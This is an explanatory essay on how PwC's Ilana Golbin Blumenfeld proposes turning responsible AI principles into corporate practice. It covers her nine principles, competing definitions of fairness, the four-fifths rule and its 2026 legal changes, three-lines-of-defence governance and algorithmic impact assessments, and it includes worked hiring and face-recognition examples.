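# Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld on turning responsible AI principles into corporate practice

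## Her work at PwC and the nine AI principles

Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld is a data scientist and a principal at PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, where she leads research on responsible AI. Responsible AI means the practices an organisation uses to try to make its AI systems reliable, fair, explainable, secure and accountable. Many organisations have published principles for their use of AI. Golbin Blumenfeld argues that such principles change little until a firm decides what each one means for a particular system, names someone responsible for that system, and checks it as closely as its risks warrant.

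According to Advertising Week's 2025 speaker biography, *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, she has built and assessed machine learning models for more than fifteen years and has led PwC's global research and development on responsible AI since 2018. She was a manager in the firm's AI accelerator in July 2018, when she spoke to SiliconANGLE for *Decoding the black box of AI*, and was a director by March 2021. Her current title, given in the byline of her article *Algorithmic impact assessments*, is Principal, Responsible AI, PwC US. She published most of her earlier work as Ilana Golbin, so citations often give her surname as "Golbin".

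She has published little, mostly with co-authors. In 2021 she wrote two short articles with Maria Luciana Axente, then PwC's responsible AI lead in the UK. These were *9 ethical AI principles for organizations to follow*, for the World Economic Forum, and *Ethical AI*, for PwC. She later wrote *Good governance for AI*, about generative AI, with her PwC colleagues Kosar and Sen. She alone signed the article on algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented reviews of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards. The bibliographic entry *Ilana Golbin* also lists three technical papers from 2019 to 2021. The first is about explaining machine learning models to business readers. *Responsible AI* (Golbin, Rao and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject to lawyers, and *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assesses a hate speech classifier.

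Less of her work is documented after 2023. The computer science bibliography dblp's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld* lists two short conference papers from 2023 and 2024, but each has sixteen authors, so neither reveals much about her own views. Her talks to the privacy professionals' association IAPP between 2021 and 2025 survive only as titles, in IAPP's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*. Interviews fill some of the gaps, especially PwC's *Responsible AI* (2021), a podcast episode from March of that year.

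PwC also sells services in the field she writes about. In *Empowering businesses to design, test, and monitor AI systems responsibly and confidently*, the firm offers clients independent testing, assessment and monitoring of their AI. When Golbin Blumenfeld argues that a company needs someone independent to review its models, she is describing work that her employer sells. The argument may still be right, but it needs support from outside PwC.

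### The risks she had in view

The host of the March 2021 podcast opened by asking whether responsible AI was about stopping robots from killing everyone. Golbin Blumenfeld replied that general AI, which she pictured as sentient machines taking over the world, was "a very far time away". Since then, AI has moved from models that mostly score or classify to agents that carry out multi-step work across a company's systems. PwC now works with the AI developer Anthropic to deploy such agents in finance and healthcare.

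Her case for attending to existing systems did not depend on that forecast. In 2021 automated systems were already helping to decide who received social benefits, who got past the first rounds of hiring, who could borrow money and, in a few instances, who got a vaccine. A mistake in any of these decisions affects a particular person, and even a simple system can make one.

She discussed policing in the most detail. Most facial recognition systems, she said, work less well on Black faces than on white ones, and such systems had already wrongly flagged people as potential criminals, though the technology can seem innocuous when it unlocks a phone. The host suggested that the fault must lie in the design, since enough varied faces exist to train a system properly. She answered that the data was a problem too. Developers often do not know where it came from. Academics built the open collections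 of faces used for training without a commercial product in mind, and those collections did not represent groups equally. Developers are also more likely to test whether a system works for people who look like themselves.

On this account, harm does not require intent. Historical data reflects how institutions behaved, which may not be how anyone wants them to behave now, and automating a decision does not remove the influence of that behavior. Golbin Blumenfeld complained that development teams seldom ask what could go wrong or whether they should build a system at all.

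### Why organisations publish AI principles

AI principles are short public statements of the values an organisation says its AI will respect, such as fairness or accountability. By 2021, governments, technology companies and religious institutions had issued them, and the Vatican had a plan for AI. Golbin and Axente note that, as of May 2019, 42 countries had adopted the principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy.

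Axente and Golbin tell executives that ethical AI is the right thing to build and that it also helps limit risks ranging from compliance failures to brand damage. In the podcast, Golbin Blumenfeld added that, in the absence of standards and regulation, she saw consumers as the ones really pushing companies to do better. A page of principles is a natural first response to such pressure, since a firm can write one long before any law requires it to act.

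Publishing AI principles is also an easy response, and Rees and Müller (2022), in *All that glitters is not gold*, report critics' worry that organisations do it as "a higher form of virtue signalling". Golbin Blumenfeld put the number of organisations with AI principles at well over 120 and called their adoption "a fantastic development", but observed that many were now trying to work out what to do with them. The World Economic Forum had reached a similar view before it published her article. In February 2021, it announced that its AI Action Alliance would work on an "implementation gap" between defining ethical standards and putting them into systems, according to AIwire's *World Economic Forum Tackling Ethical AI* (2021).

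### From two hundred principles to nine

The Forum article, published in June 2021, begins with the large number of sets of AI principles. Golbin Blumenfeld and Axente report that PwC had reviewed more than 90 sets, together containing over 200 principles, and consolidated these into nine. They also drew on human rights declarations and treaties. The article mentions most of the nine only in passing. PwC defined all of them in a report that same year, which it published in Japanese in 2022 as *責任あるAI* ("Responsible AI").

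| Principle | Kind | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Epistemic | The organisation can explain to different audiences how the model decides overall and why it made a given prediction |
| Reliability, robustness and security | Epistemic | The system works dependably and securely over time, on a suitable model and suitable data |
| Safety | General | The system does not endanger people's physical safety or mental integrity |
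| Human agency | General | The more serious the ethical risk, the more people intervene in the system's decisions |
| Fairness | General | The system treats individuals fairly whatever group they belong to, and developers avoid data with discriminatory bias |
| Data privacy | General | People control the data about them that trains or runs the system, including its reuse |
| Lawfulness and compliance | General | Everyone involved in the design obeys the law and the relevant regulations |
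| Beneficial AI | General | Development promotes common goods such as sustainability, cooperation and openness |
| Accountability | General | Everyone involved answers for the moral effects of use and misuse, and there is an identifiable responsible person or company |

The number of principles depends on how they are grouped. In August 2021, two months after the Forum article, Axente and Golbin Blumenfeld presented ten, again drawn from over 90 organisations and more than 200 principles. The tenth came from making security a separate principle. PwC's report lists security among the things a firm must establish before it can judge a system, whereas the August article lists it among the principles that guide the firm's decisions. The August article also changed interpretability slightly, calling for explanations of specific predictions only in high-risk cases.

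Neither article explains how the reviewers decided that two differently worded principles were the same, so readers cannot check those decisions. The list is more useful as a summary of what organisations were promising by 2021 than as proof that they agreed.

### What a firm must know before it can judge a system

The more original part of the Forum article is its division of the principles into two kinds. Epistemic principles set out what an organisation has to know before it can tell whether a system meets any ethical standard. General principles describe how the system should behave. In practice, the epistemic principles come first, because a firm cannot judge the behaviour of a system it does not understand. Golbin Blumenfeld had already told SiliconANGLE in 2018 that firms need to build explainability into their models to avoid unintended harm.

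Suppose a bank finds that its loan approval model refuses women more often than men. The women who applied may have had larger existing debts, or the model may be relying on a detail, such as a career break, that acts as a proxy for gender, a protected attribute (a characteristic on which a decision may not discriminate). If nobody can explain how the model arrives at its outputs, the bank cannot tell which has happened. It then cannot check whether it is keeping its promise of fairness, or give rejected applicants an honest reason. Reliability matters too, because if the same application can succeed one week and fail the next, a fairness test in March is a poor guide to what the model will do in April.

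The two kinds are less distinct than this suggests. The bank found the gap in refusals by counting, without examining the model, so it can do some checks on a system it does not understand. But counting can miss problems. *Ethical AI*, an article from PwC Australia, describes a fictional lender called ExampleBank. Its algorithm learned that business customers in financial hardship were the most profitable in the long run, because they accumulated more debt and paid more interest, and it approved their loans. Comparing approval rates between men and women might have revealed nothing wrong. ExampleBank discovered the problem through missed repayments, complaints and bad press. If its staff had been able to see what the model was rewarding, they might have caught the problem before launch.

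Few firms were sure they had this kind of understanding. In a 2020 survey, PwC asked just over 1,000 executives in the US, the UK, Japan and India whether they could explain or justify a decision that AI had made in their part of the business. Only 27% were certain they could, while another 41% thought they could do so reasonably well.

Gathering knowledge of this sort can also conflict with another principle. To show that a loan model treats religious groups alike, a bank has to know its applicants' religion, which many of them would rather keep private. In the podcast, Golbin Blumenfeld described "a delicate balance" between privacy and the ability to test for bias. She prefers to call a system "bias aware" rather than "bias free" because she does not believe anyone can remove bias altogether.

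### Which principles different sectors choose

PwC also tracked which kinds of organisation favour which principles. All of them prioritise fairness, Golbin Blumenfeld and Axente report. Safety is more common in industries that deal with physical assets than in those that deal with information, as one might expect, given that a faulty industrial robot can injure someone in a way that a faulty credit score cannot. Lawfulness appears most often in sets from government agencies, associations and consortiums. Every organisation has to obey the law, but few list it as an ethical principle. (PwC itself now does something close to this: the AI principles that PwC publishes for its own network begin with compliance with applicable laws and regulations.)

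These patterns describe what organisations choose to publish, which may differ from what worries them. In PwC's 2020 survey of executives, reliability, robustness and security ranked first or second among the ethical principles in every industry. Fairness mattered more to the firms that had gone furthest in adopting AI. Perhaps the public expects a statement of values to mention fairness, while managers can most easily imagine having to deal with a system that breaks down.

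### From principles to norms

Golbin Blumenfeld and Axente want organisations to translate principles into norms and practices, "which can then be governed", rather than rely on a list alone. A norm here is a rule specific enough that someone can check whether a team has followed it. For example, accountability might become a rule that a named manager must sign off on each model before it goes into use. An auditor can check for a signature more easily than for accountability in general.

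PwC's report likewise describes a firm turning its principles into standards and then into design and governance requirements, with ethical checkpoints at each stage of product development. Golbin Blumenfeld had expressed a similar idea in the 2018 interview, when she recommended a central AI strategy partly because it lets a company set up one auditing process that everyone must follow.

The August 2021 article adds a test, called traceability, of whether the translation has worked. A company should be able to trace every decision with ethical implications to a human right and a declared corporate principle. This guards against norms drifting from the values they were meant to serve, but it is less help to a team that still has to turn a principle into a norm. That is fairly straightforward for accountability, since the principle already calls for an identifiable person or company. Fairness,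 the one principle that every kind of organisation prioritises, offers much less guidance, so the article recommends that firms define it case by case, in light of local law and custom.

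## Why a principle does not tell a firm what to do

A firm that promises fair hiring software still has to decide whom the software should treat fairly, at which stage of hiring, and by what measure. Golbin and Axente argue that the word "fair" alone does not specify "the who, what, where and how". Two teams could both believe they had kept the promise yet build systems that reject different people. Golbin Blumenfeld's case that principles alone fail starts with these decisions and then turns to what happens inside a firm that leaves them open.

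The people who build an AI system often end up deciding how to apply a principle. In *What is fair when it comes to AI bias?*, a 2019 article in PwC's management magazine strategy+business, Golbin Blumenfeld and Anand Rao, then the firm's global leader for AI, describe a gap at most organisations between what data scientists are building and what company leaders want. A data scientist with no instructions about fairness may just build the most accurate model.

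A firm can also end up using its software vendor's definition of fairness. In the PwC podcast of March 2021, Golbin Blumenfeld said most cloud vendors were adding tools for measuring bias to their machine learning platforms. She said these tools probably did not use the definition of fairness that a given customer would want, "because no one has told them what that means". A team that gets a clean result from such a tool has met the vendor's standard, perhaps without realising that it could have chosen another.

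Her last premise would hold even if the firm had defined fairness perfectly, because a definition of fairness covers how a system should treat people and leaves open whether anyone should build it. She wanted firms to make "should we do this?" a routine question, because teams seldom ask it. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argue that reducing racial bias in facial recognition for the police is inseparable from the question of whether police use of it is legitimate.

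Anyone can test the first of these premises with arithmetic. But the claims about leaders, data scientists and vendors are her observations as a consultant, and she gives no figures for them in these texts.

### Fairness as a choice between definitions

Rao and Golbin Blumenfeld distinguish bias, which they define as discrimination for or against a defined group, from fairness, which they call "a social construct". People who call an algorithm biased are often applying one definition of fairness, and someone with another definition may disagree about the same outputs. Rao and Golbin Blumenfeld count at least 20 mathematical definitions of fairness. A college, for instance, can pursue fairness in treatment by judging every candidate on the same test scores and grades, or fairness in outcome by setting slightly different requirements for students from disadvantaged backgrounds.

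Rao and Golbin Blumenfeld's main example is a credit card company that wants to treat men and women fairly and uses an algorithm to sort applicants into good and bad risks. The risk team wants few false positives, meaning bad risks that the model scores as good, because they cost the company money. The marketing team wants to issue as many cards as possible. Nothing will fully satisfy both, so Rao and Golbin Blumenfeld advise the teams to strike a balance that "everyone can live with".

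The case shows why a data scientist needs instructions, but it is less clearly about fairness. Marketing and risk disagree over how many bad risks the company should accept in total. Fairness between the sexes depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed between men and women. The two teams could agree on a total while the model turned away far more creditworthy women than creditworthy men.

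The article suggests six questions for a firm to discuss before it rolls out a system:

- What decision will the algorithm help to make?
- Which decision maker or business group will use it?
- Which protected attributes matter?
- Who will experience the effects?
- Can the firm clearly describe the steps it took to treat those people fairly?
- How will it explain the decision process to key stakeholders?

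A team that can answer these six questions has gone well beyond "be fair". But none of them is about whether to build the system, a question she pressed in the podcast two years later.

### Contextualisation

In their June 2021 article, Golbin and Axente extend this advice from fairness to every principle. They call it contextualisation, which means deciding what a general principle requires for one system, given local law, social norms and the people affected. They divide the local influences into "compliance ethics", which covers a jurisdiction's laws and regulations, and "beyond compliance ethics", which covers its social and cultural norms. For example, a lender might be legally allowed to score applicants on their shopping habits, but customers might still consider it prying. A firm has to find out who has a stake in the system, what they value and where those values conflict. Key stakeholders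 then define what fairness means for them.

Hiring is the article's example of how the law varies. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, looks at selection rates, the share of each group's applicants an employer selects. Under its four-fifths rule, a group's rate is a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the highest rate for any group. The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects people from direct and indirect discrimination, whether a human or an automated system makes the decision. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but an employer whose practice puts women at a particular disadvantage has to justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

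Golbin and Axente write that the EEOC "requires" equal opportunity by this metric, which is too strong. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for spotting disparities, and an employer that fails it can still defend its practice.

An invented example shows how much judgments of fairness depend on the measure. An employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants and hires only qualified people. It hires 60 of the 75 qualified men and 40 of the 50 qualified women. The table compares this outcome with two ways of passing the four-fifths test.

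| Illustration | Men hired | Women hired | Women's selection rate divided by men's | Qualified man's chance | Qualified woman's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hiring | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 80% | 80% |
| Eight more qualified women | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 80% | 96% |
| Same 100 jobs, different split | 55 | 45 | 0.82 | 73% | 90% |

In the original hiring, qualified men and women have the same chance of getting a job, but the employer fails the test because it selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. It can pass by hiring eight more qualified women, but then a qualified woman has a 96% chance of getting a job, while a qualified man has an 80% chance. If it has only 100 jobs to fill, it must also turn away some of the qualified men it would have hired.

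A vendor's tool that compared selection rates would flag the original hiring, while one that compared the chances of qualified applicants would pass it. Neither the employer's promise to be fair nor the arithmetic determines which tool to use, and the arithmetic does not test whether the label "qualified" is right. If the employer decides who is qualified by testing for something the job does not require, the equal 80% chances are little evidence of fairness. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the question under US civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

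### The four-fifths rule in 2026

The American half of the comparison has changed since Golbin Blumenfeld and Axente wrote it. The four-fifths rule belongs to the law on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more harshly on one protected group. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

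Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. An April 2025 executive order told them all to "deprioritize" it, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The EEOC then began closing existing complaints. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a former Amazon delivery driver who alleged that strict quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this fell hardest on women. She sued the agency after it dismissed her charge. On June 4, 2026, the EEOC approved an enforcement plan that formally abandons disparate-impact enforcement, according to the law firm Day Pitney.

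Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on employee selection unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. The opinion's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. The opinion would also let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. The EEOC's agenda called for a final withdrawal of the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

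Title VII itself still allows disparate-impact claims. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can bring them, and a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools. If the employer in the example keeps its original hiring decisions, the women it rejected could sue, though it has a reasonable defence if its test of who is qualified is sound. If it hires eight more women to improve the ratio, it may be doing what the Office of Legal Counsel regards as intentional discrimination.

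This supports the case for contextualisation, since a team that copied the four-fifths rule into its software in 2021 and never reviewed it would now be relying on a doubtful account of the law. A firm also has to contextualise its principles again when the law changes, which the 2021 articles do not discuss.

### When definitions of fairness conflict

Rao and Golbin Blumenfeld say that in choosing one definition of fairness "we violate some aspect of the others". The formal results are narrower. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan studied scores that estimate how likely a person is to have some trait, such as being a good credit risk. They considered three requirements:

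- A given score means the same probability in each group.
- People who have the trait get the same average score in each group.
- People who lack the trait get the same average score in each group.

They proved that no score can meet all three unless prediction is perfect or the trait is equally common in each group.

Chouldechova reached a related result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). In hiring terms, the following equation holds for each group:

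FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified. PPV is the share of hires who are qualified, FNR is the share of qualified applicants whom the employer rejects, and FPR is the share of unqualified applicants whom it hires. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs have to differ, unless the employer hires no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones.

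Suppose the employer in the example becomes less accurate. It still hires 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women, but it also hires 15 unqualified men and 10 unqualified women. In both groups, 80% of those hired are qualified, and 80% of qualified applicants get a job. But 60% of unqualified men (15 of 25) also get a job, compared with 20% of unqualified women (10 of 50). The employer cannot make those last two rates equal without making one of the other pairs unequal.

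In the original example, no unqualified applicant was hired, so that conflict disappears. Both groups have the same PPV, FNR and FPR, even though their base rates differ. Other definitions of fairness are still not met, because selection rates are unequal and rejected men were more likely to be qualified than rejected women (15 of 40, compared with 10 of 60).

The article's claim is a sound warning but too strong as a general rule, because some definitions are compatible. A firm should find out which conflicts it faces before it gives anything up. This is hard because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

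### Who gets to define fairness

The 2019 article leaves the choice of definition to business leaders and data scientists, with help from other specialists in the firm. In the credit card case, the "everyone" who has to live with the result refers to two departments. Applicants also have to live with it, but they have no part in the decision. A firm could follow this advice carefully, reach full agreement among its staff, and still adopt a definition that rejected applicants would find indefensible.

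Golbin Blumenfeld's later texts partly answer this. In their August 2021 article, Axente and Golbin mention employees, customers and local communities among those whose views may differ, and tell firms to find out what stakeholders value and discuss the conflicts. Their traceability test also ties decisions to human rights, which applicants have even if nobody consults them. In the podcast, Golbin Blumenfeld added that teams with more varied backgrounds and perspectives are more likely to notice problems.

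None of this guarantees an applicant a say. The consumer pressure she welcomed works best for people the firm wants as customers, and a rejected job applicant may not be one. A right to equal treatment rules out many practices, but it does not settle whether the employer in the example should equalise selection rates or the chances of qualified applicants. The articles also do not explain who should speak for the people affected, or who decides if they disagree with the firm.

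Good intentions may not be enough to turn a principle into practice. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people involved in designing and governing AI systems against human trafficking, a field where commitment to helping victims is strong. Some ethical concerns shaped the systems, while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped, depending on the institutions and professions in which people worked. A choice of data that looks technical can expose sex workers to surveillance, because features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that organisations need lasting arrangements for bringing the knowledge of affected communities into design.

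### The dispute over the "gap"

Golbin Blumenfeld talks of translating principles and putting practices behind them, which implies that the principles come first and the difficulty lies in applying them. Much of the research literature has taken the same view. Schiff and colleagues offer five explanations for what they call the principles-to-practices gap:

- AI affects people in more ways than engineers are used to considering.
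- Responsibility is spread across so many hands that nobody clearly has it.
- Engineers and social scientists frame problems differently.
- There are too many tools, few of them well tested.
- Organisational processes and norms get in the way.

Several of these resemble her premises about leaders, data scientists and vendors' software. Schiff and colleagues also consider whether firms publish principles mainly for show. They think some firms may, but prefer to see organisations as coalitions of people with mixed motives. They recommend repeated impact assessments that involve the people affected, which is a more participatory remedy than the 2019 article's.

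Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, argue that talk of a gap between principles and practices misleadingly makes the two seem separate and fixed, with movement between them in only one direction. They studied three startups that were working on both and found them intertwined, with values that changed over time and with circumstances. Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, object to demands for clear, actionable rules whose purpose is to speed up adoption or create trust. Axente and Golbin Blumenfeld invite this criticism when they tell companies that grounding decisions in human rights and the companies' own values may earn them the benefit of the doubt if something goes wrong.

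Ruster and Davis's criticism applies only partly to contextualisation, because in contextualisation people work out what fairness means for a particular system. But her account goes mostly in one direction, from principle to norm to governance, and traceability offers no obvious way to revise a principle that proves inadequate in a project. If Ruster and Davis are right, a hiring team that discovers the conflict between selection rates and qualified applicants' chances should be able to get the company to reconsider what it promised.

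It is unclear how far their finding extends, because three startups that were already reworking their principles are a small and favourable sample. In a company that small, the people who write the values may well sit next to the people who build the product. In a large bank, the principles may come from head office and the model from a team, or a vendor, that had no part in writing them. Where that happens, the separation is real, and someone still has to tell the team what "fair" means for its model.

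## Who answers for a system and how closely it is checked

A team that defines fairness clearly can still build a model that doesn't meet the definition, and it may be slow to notice faults in its own work. When the host of the PwC podcast asked Golbin Blumenfeld in March 2021 how to build AI responsibly, she said it mainly requires governance and accountability, with more rigorous review for sensitive uses.

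### The three lines of defence

She divides responsibility for a system using a risk management model called the three lines of defence. One group builds and owns the system, another reviews it independently, and a third checks that the firm's controls work. The questions in the table are paraphrased from hers, and the bank is an added example.

| Line | At a bank with a loan model | Question to answer |
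|---|---|---|
| First | The lending team that builds and uses the model | Who is ultimately responsible for this application, and who oversees its development? |
| Second | A risk team that does not report to the head of lending | Does someone have the task of reviewing this system independently? |
| Third | Internal audit | What controls does the firm have for telling whether teams developed their systems properly? |

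The auditors find out whether the risk team tested the loan model, whether the test could have exposed a serious fault, and whether anyone acted on the result. They do not need to test the model again.

"In the vast majority of applications, most of that does not exist," Golbin Blumenfeld said. She gave no figures, so this is a consultant's impression of the firms she had seen. She said a team usually has an appealing idea, puts a model into production and waits to see what happens.

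Schuett (2023) writes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that banks widely adopted the three lines model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He mentions a 2021 post on AI governance by Rao and Golbin Blumenfeld as notable practitioner work, but says that its short section on the model "only scratches the surface". He found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units.

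Schuett reviews the arguments of the model's critics, who point to failures that could easily recur with AI. The builders profit from taking risks. The reviewers may work too closely with them, lack the skill to challenge them, or see only what the builders choose to show. With several layers of checking, each group may also assume that another has dealt with the problem. Schuett still thinks the model can work, depending on how a firm implements it. For the bank, that means the risk team needs its own access to the AI model and data, and enough authority to delay a launch that the head of lending wants.

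These weaknesses matter more as responsibility moves towards the teams that build AI systems. In a PwC (2025) survey of 310 US business leaders, 56% said that first-line teams such as engineering and data now led their responsible AI work. PwC welcomes this because those teams make the decisions that governance is meant to influence, but they also have the strongest reasons to launch a system.

PwC's *Responsible AI and internal audit* (2025), which Golbin Blumenfeld did not sign, urges internal auditors to help design AI systems, especially high-risk ones. Auditors might catch problems earlier this way, but those who helped design a control would later have to judge their own work.

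### New governance or existing governance

In the podcast, Golbin Blumenfeld wanted a governance structure designed specifically for AI and automated decisions, separate from data or privacy governance. The host took her to mean that companies had to create new systems because their existing ones did not suit AI. She did not quite agree, saying that companies often did not know which of their own staff were already working on the problem, and that many had governance models they could build on.

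She has since returned to the subject of existing governance. Her article on algorithmic impact assessments presents them as possible additions to reviews that a firm already runs. The healthcare technology company Notable's outline of its August 2023 interview with her, *Responsible AI and its application in healthcare with Ilana Golbin*, lists a segment on why responsible AI "should fit within existing governance capabilities".

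The two positions are compatible if a firm keeps its existing committees, approval forms and audit schedule but adds questions about AI and people able to judge the answers. For instance, a bank's privacy officer can confirm that a loan model handles applicants' data lawfully without learning whether it will stay accurate when the economy changes. Someone must be assigned to ask that, so simply handing AI to the privacy office would not meet her 2021 demand.

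Her texts do not specify whose decision stands when the privacy office approves a system and the AI reviewers object. A firm that adds AI to existing structures needs a rule for this before the first disagreement.

### Extending the data protection review

Golbin Blumenfeld's fullest account of how to check a system is her article on algorithmic impact assessments. PwC gives no date for it, and the clues conflict. The byline gives her title as principal, though PwC still listed her as a director in April 2025, while the text mentions neither generative AI nor the EU AI Act. Golbin Blumenfeld sets four goals for an assessment:

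- **Capture the risk.** "Risk gating criteria" sort systems by how much scrutiny they need, and the riskier ones may need approval from more senior people.
- **Cover the whole lifecycle.** The assessment runs from strategy and planning through training data, model development and deployment to monitoring.
- **Involve many stakeholders.** Staff from across the firm, and possibly outside members such as an ethics board, discuss benefits and risks, how likely each is, and whether the controls work.
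- **Support a go/no-go decision.** The firm decides whether to put the model into production and later whether to keep, retrain, redesign or retire it.

Golbin Blumenfeld suggests that companies could extend the data protection impact assessment, the review that EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data, to cover AI. Many companies already run these reviews, so they could add questions about AI without much extra work. She also thinks the existing review can miss harm. Her example is a social media user's "likes", from which a model can infer gender, sexuality, age, race and political affiliation. She writes that likes are not personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so a firm might not have to assess this use.

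Her reading of the law is doubtful, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and likes attached to someone's account would normally qualify. But the gap she describes does exist for other systems. A transport company could use anonymous passenger counts to train a model that selects bus routes to cut. The cuts might leave disabled passengers stranded, even though the model processed no personal data.

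An extended review can also have the same weaknesses as the original. The law professor Andrew Selbst (2021) points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that companies do not have to publish data protection assessments and have wide freedom to decide when to consult the people affected.

### Sorting systems by risk

Risk tiering means sorting AI uses by possible harm so that riskier ones get more scrutiny. It saves effort because, as PwC warns in its survey report, a committee that reviews every system soon becomes a bottleneck. Golbin Blumenfeld contrasts a simple workflow automation with a project that uses facial recognition data, but does not list criteria for separating them.

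Canada's government has published criteria for its own agencies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the government's questionnaire, which asks, among other things, whether the stakes are very high and whether the effects are reversible. The answers produce a score, which determines the system's tier. Critics call this a shallow form of accountability because an agency can complete much of the questionnaire without explaining how the system works.

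Selbst adds that fixed questions can find only the problems their writers foresaw. He cites a satirical paper in which Keyes, Hutson and Durbin applied audit frameworks for fairness, accountability and transparency to an algorithm that chose which elderly people to turn into food. An audit could find bias in the selection and still miss that the project itself was wrong. Selbst prefers open questions, such as why a team chose its data and what effects it expects. A firm could reasonably use a short fixed form to assign a tier and save the open questions for systems in the higher tiers.

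Teams also have a reason to make their systems sound harmless, since a high tier means more work and delay. The same incentive can lead them to choose less risky designs. Selbst reports an argument from US environmental law that the cost of a full impact statement pushes developers towards designs that qualify for a shorter review. An AI team might similarly replace facial recognition with a key card. Reviewers have to check whether the team changed the system or only its description.

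A firm can't assign a tier to a tool that nobody has declared. PwC recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems, and in an article for auditors it tells them to check that the inventory is complete, including third-party tools and AI features embedded in other software. Auditors can compare the inventory with purchasing records, for example, but this is less likely to reveal a recruiter who pastes CVs into a free chatbot from a personal account. The firm also needs staff to report such uses, and they may not if the only result is a ban.

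### Two systems taken through the process

This example applies Golbin Blumenfeld's four goals to her two kinds of system. The companies, thresholds and job titles are invented. One system reads suppliers' invoices and sends each to the department that must approve it. The other searches a shop's camera footage for the faces of people the retailer has banned for theft.

| Step | Invoice routing | Face search |
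|---|---|---|
| Tier | Low: staff can easily correct mistakes, and a person still approves each payment | High: a mistake can lead staff to accuse an innocent person |
| Owner | Accounts manager | Head of store security |
| Reviewers | A risk analyst checks the intake form | AI risk, privacy and legal teams, with an outside ethics board |
| Evidence | Results on 500 past invoices and a check of data access | Data protection assessment, error rates from the shop's own cameras for different groups, a complaints process, and reasons why a less intrusive measure would not work |
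| Approver | Finance director | Executive risk committee, without the head of security voting |
| Monitoring | Monthly count of misrouted invoices | A log of every alert and its outcome, reviewed weekly |
| Retrain or redesign | More than 5% of invoices go to the wrong department | False alerts exceed the approved limit or fall more heavily on one group |
| Retire | New accounting software does the same job | The law forbids the use, thefts do not fall, or the team cannot correct the errors |

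The invoice tool could be running within days, but the face search needs more evidence because its headline accuracy is misleading. Suppose 10,000 people enter the shop each day, and 10 of them are on the banned list. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool clears 99.9% of shoppers who are not on the list, but it would still wrongly flag about 10 of them a day. If it also recognises 9 of the 10 banned people, staff receive about 19 alerts, more than half of which point to the wrong person.

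The reviewers send the project back, and the security team sets the tool to require a closer match. In a new trial it wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 innocent shoppers, about one a day, but recognises just 6 of the 10 banned people. The committee must decide whether catching those six is worth one false accusation a day. Golbin Blumenfeld calls for "an appropriate balance of benefits and mitigated risks", a standard that identifies what to weigh but doesn't specify how much error is acceptable.

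Approval applies to a particular use. If the human resources department later uses the invoice software to sort job applications, the code may hardly change, but the tool can now keep someone from getting a job. It should go through approval again from the start and receive a higher tier. Lifecycle controls, the checks placed at each stage from planning to retirement, are meant to catch this sort of change. Companies increasingly assess a system several times during its life, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025).

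### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is something the parties to an assessment have agreed to measure as a stand-in for harm. For example, an environmental assessment may record pollutants in a river but not the illnesses they cause.

The retailer chose to measure impact by the number of false alerts. One false alert a day might mean that a different person is humiliated once each day, or that the same regular customer can no longer shop in peace because they resemble someone on the list. The count is the same in both cases, so the committee would learn the difference only if it had asked about repeated alerts or heard from the customer.

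In 2018 Facebook worked with a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The assessors found that Facebook had affected rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessors' report did not mention the flight of 650,000 Rohingya refugees to Bangladesh, a crisis to which critics accused Facebook of contributing. After the assessment and public pressure, Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military.

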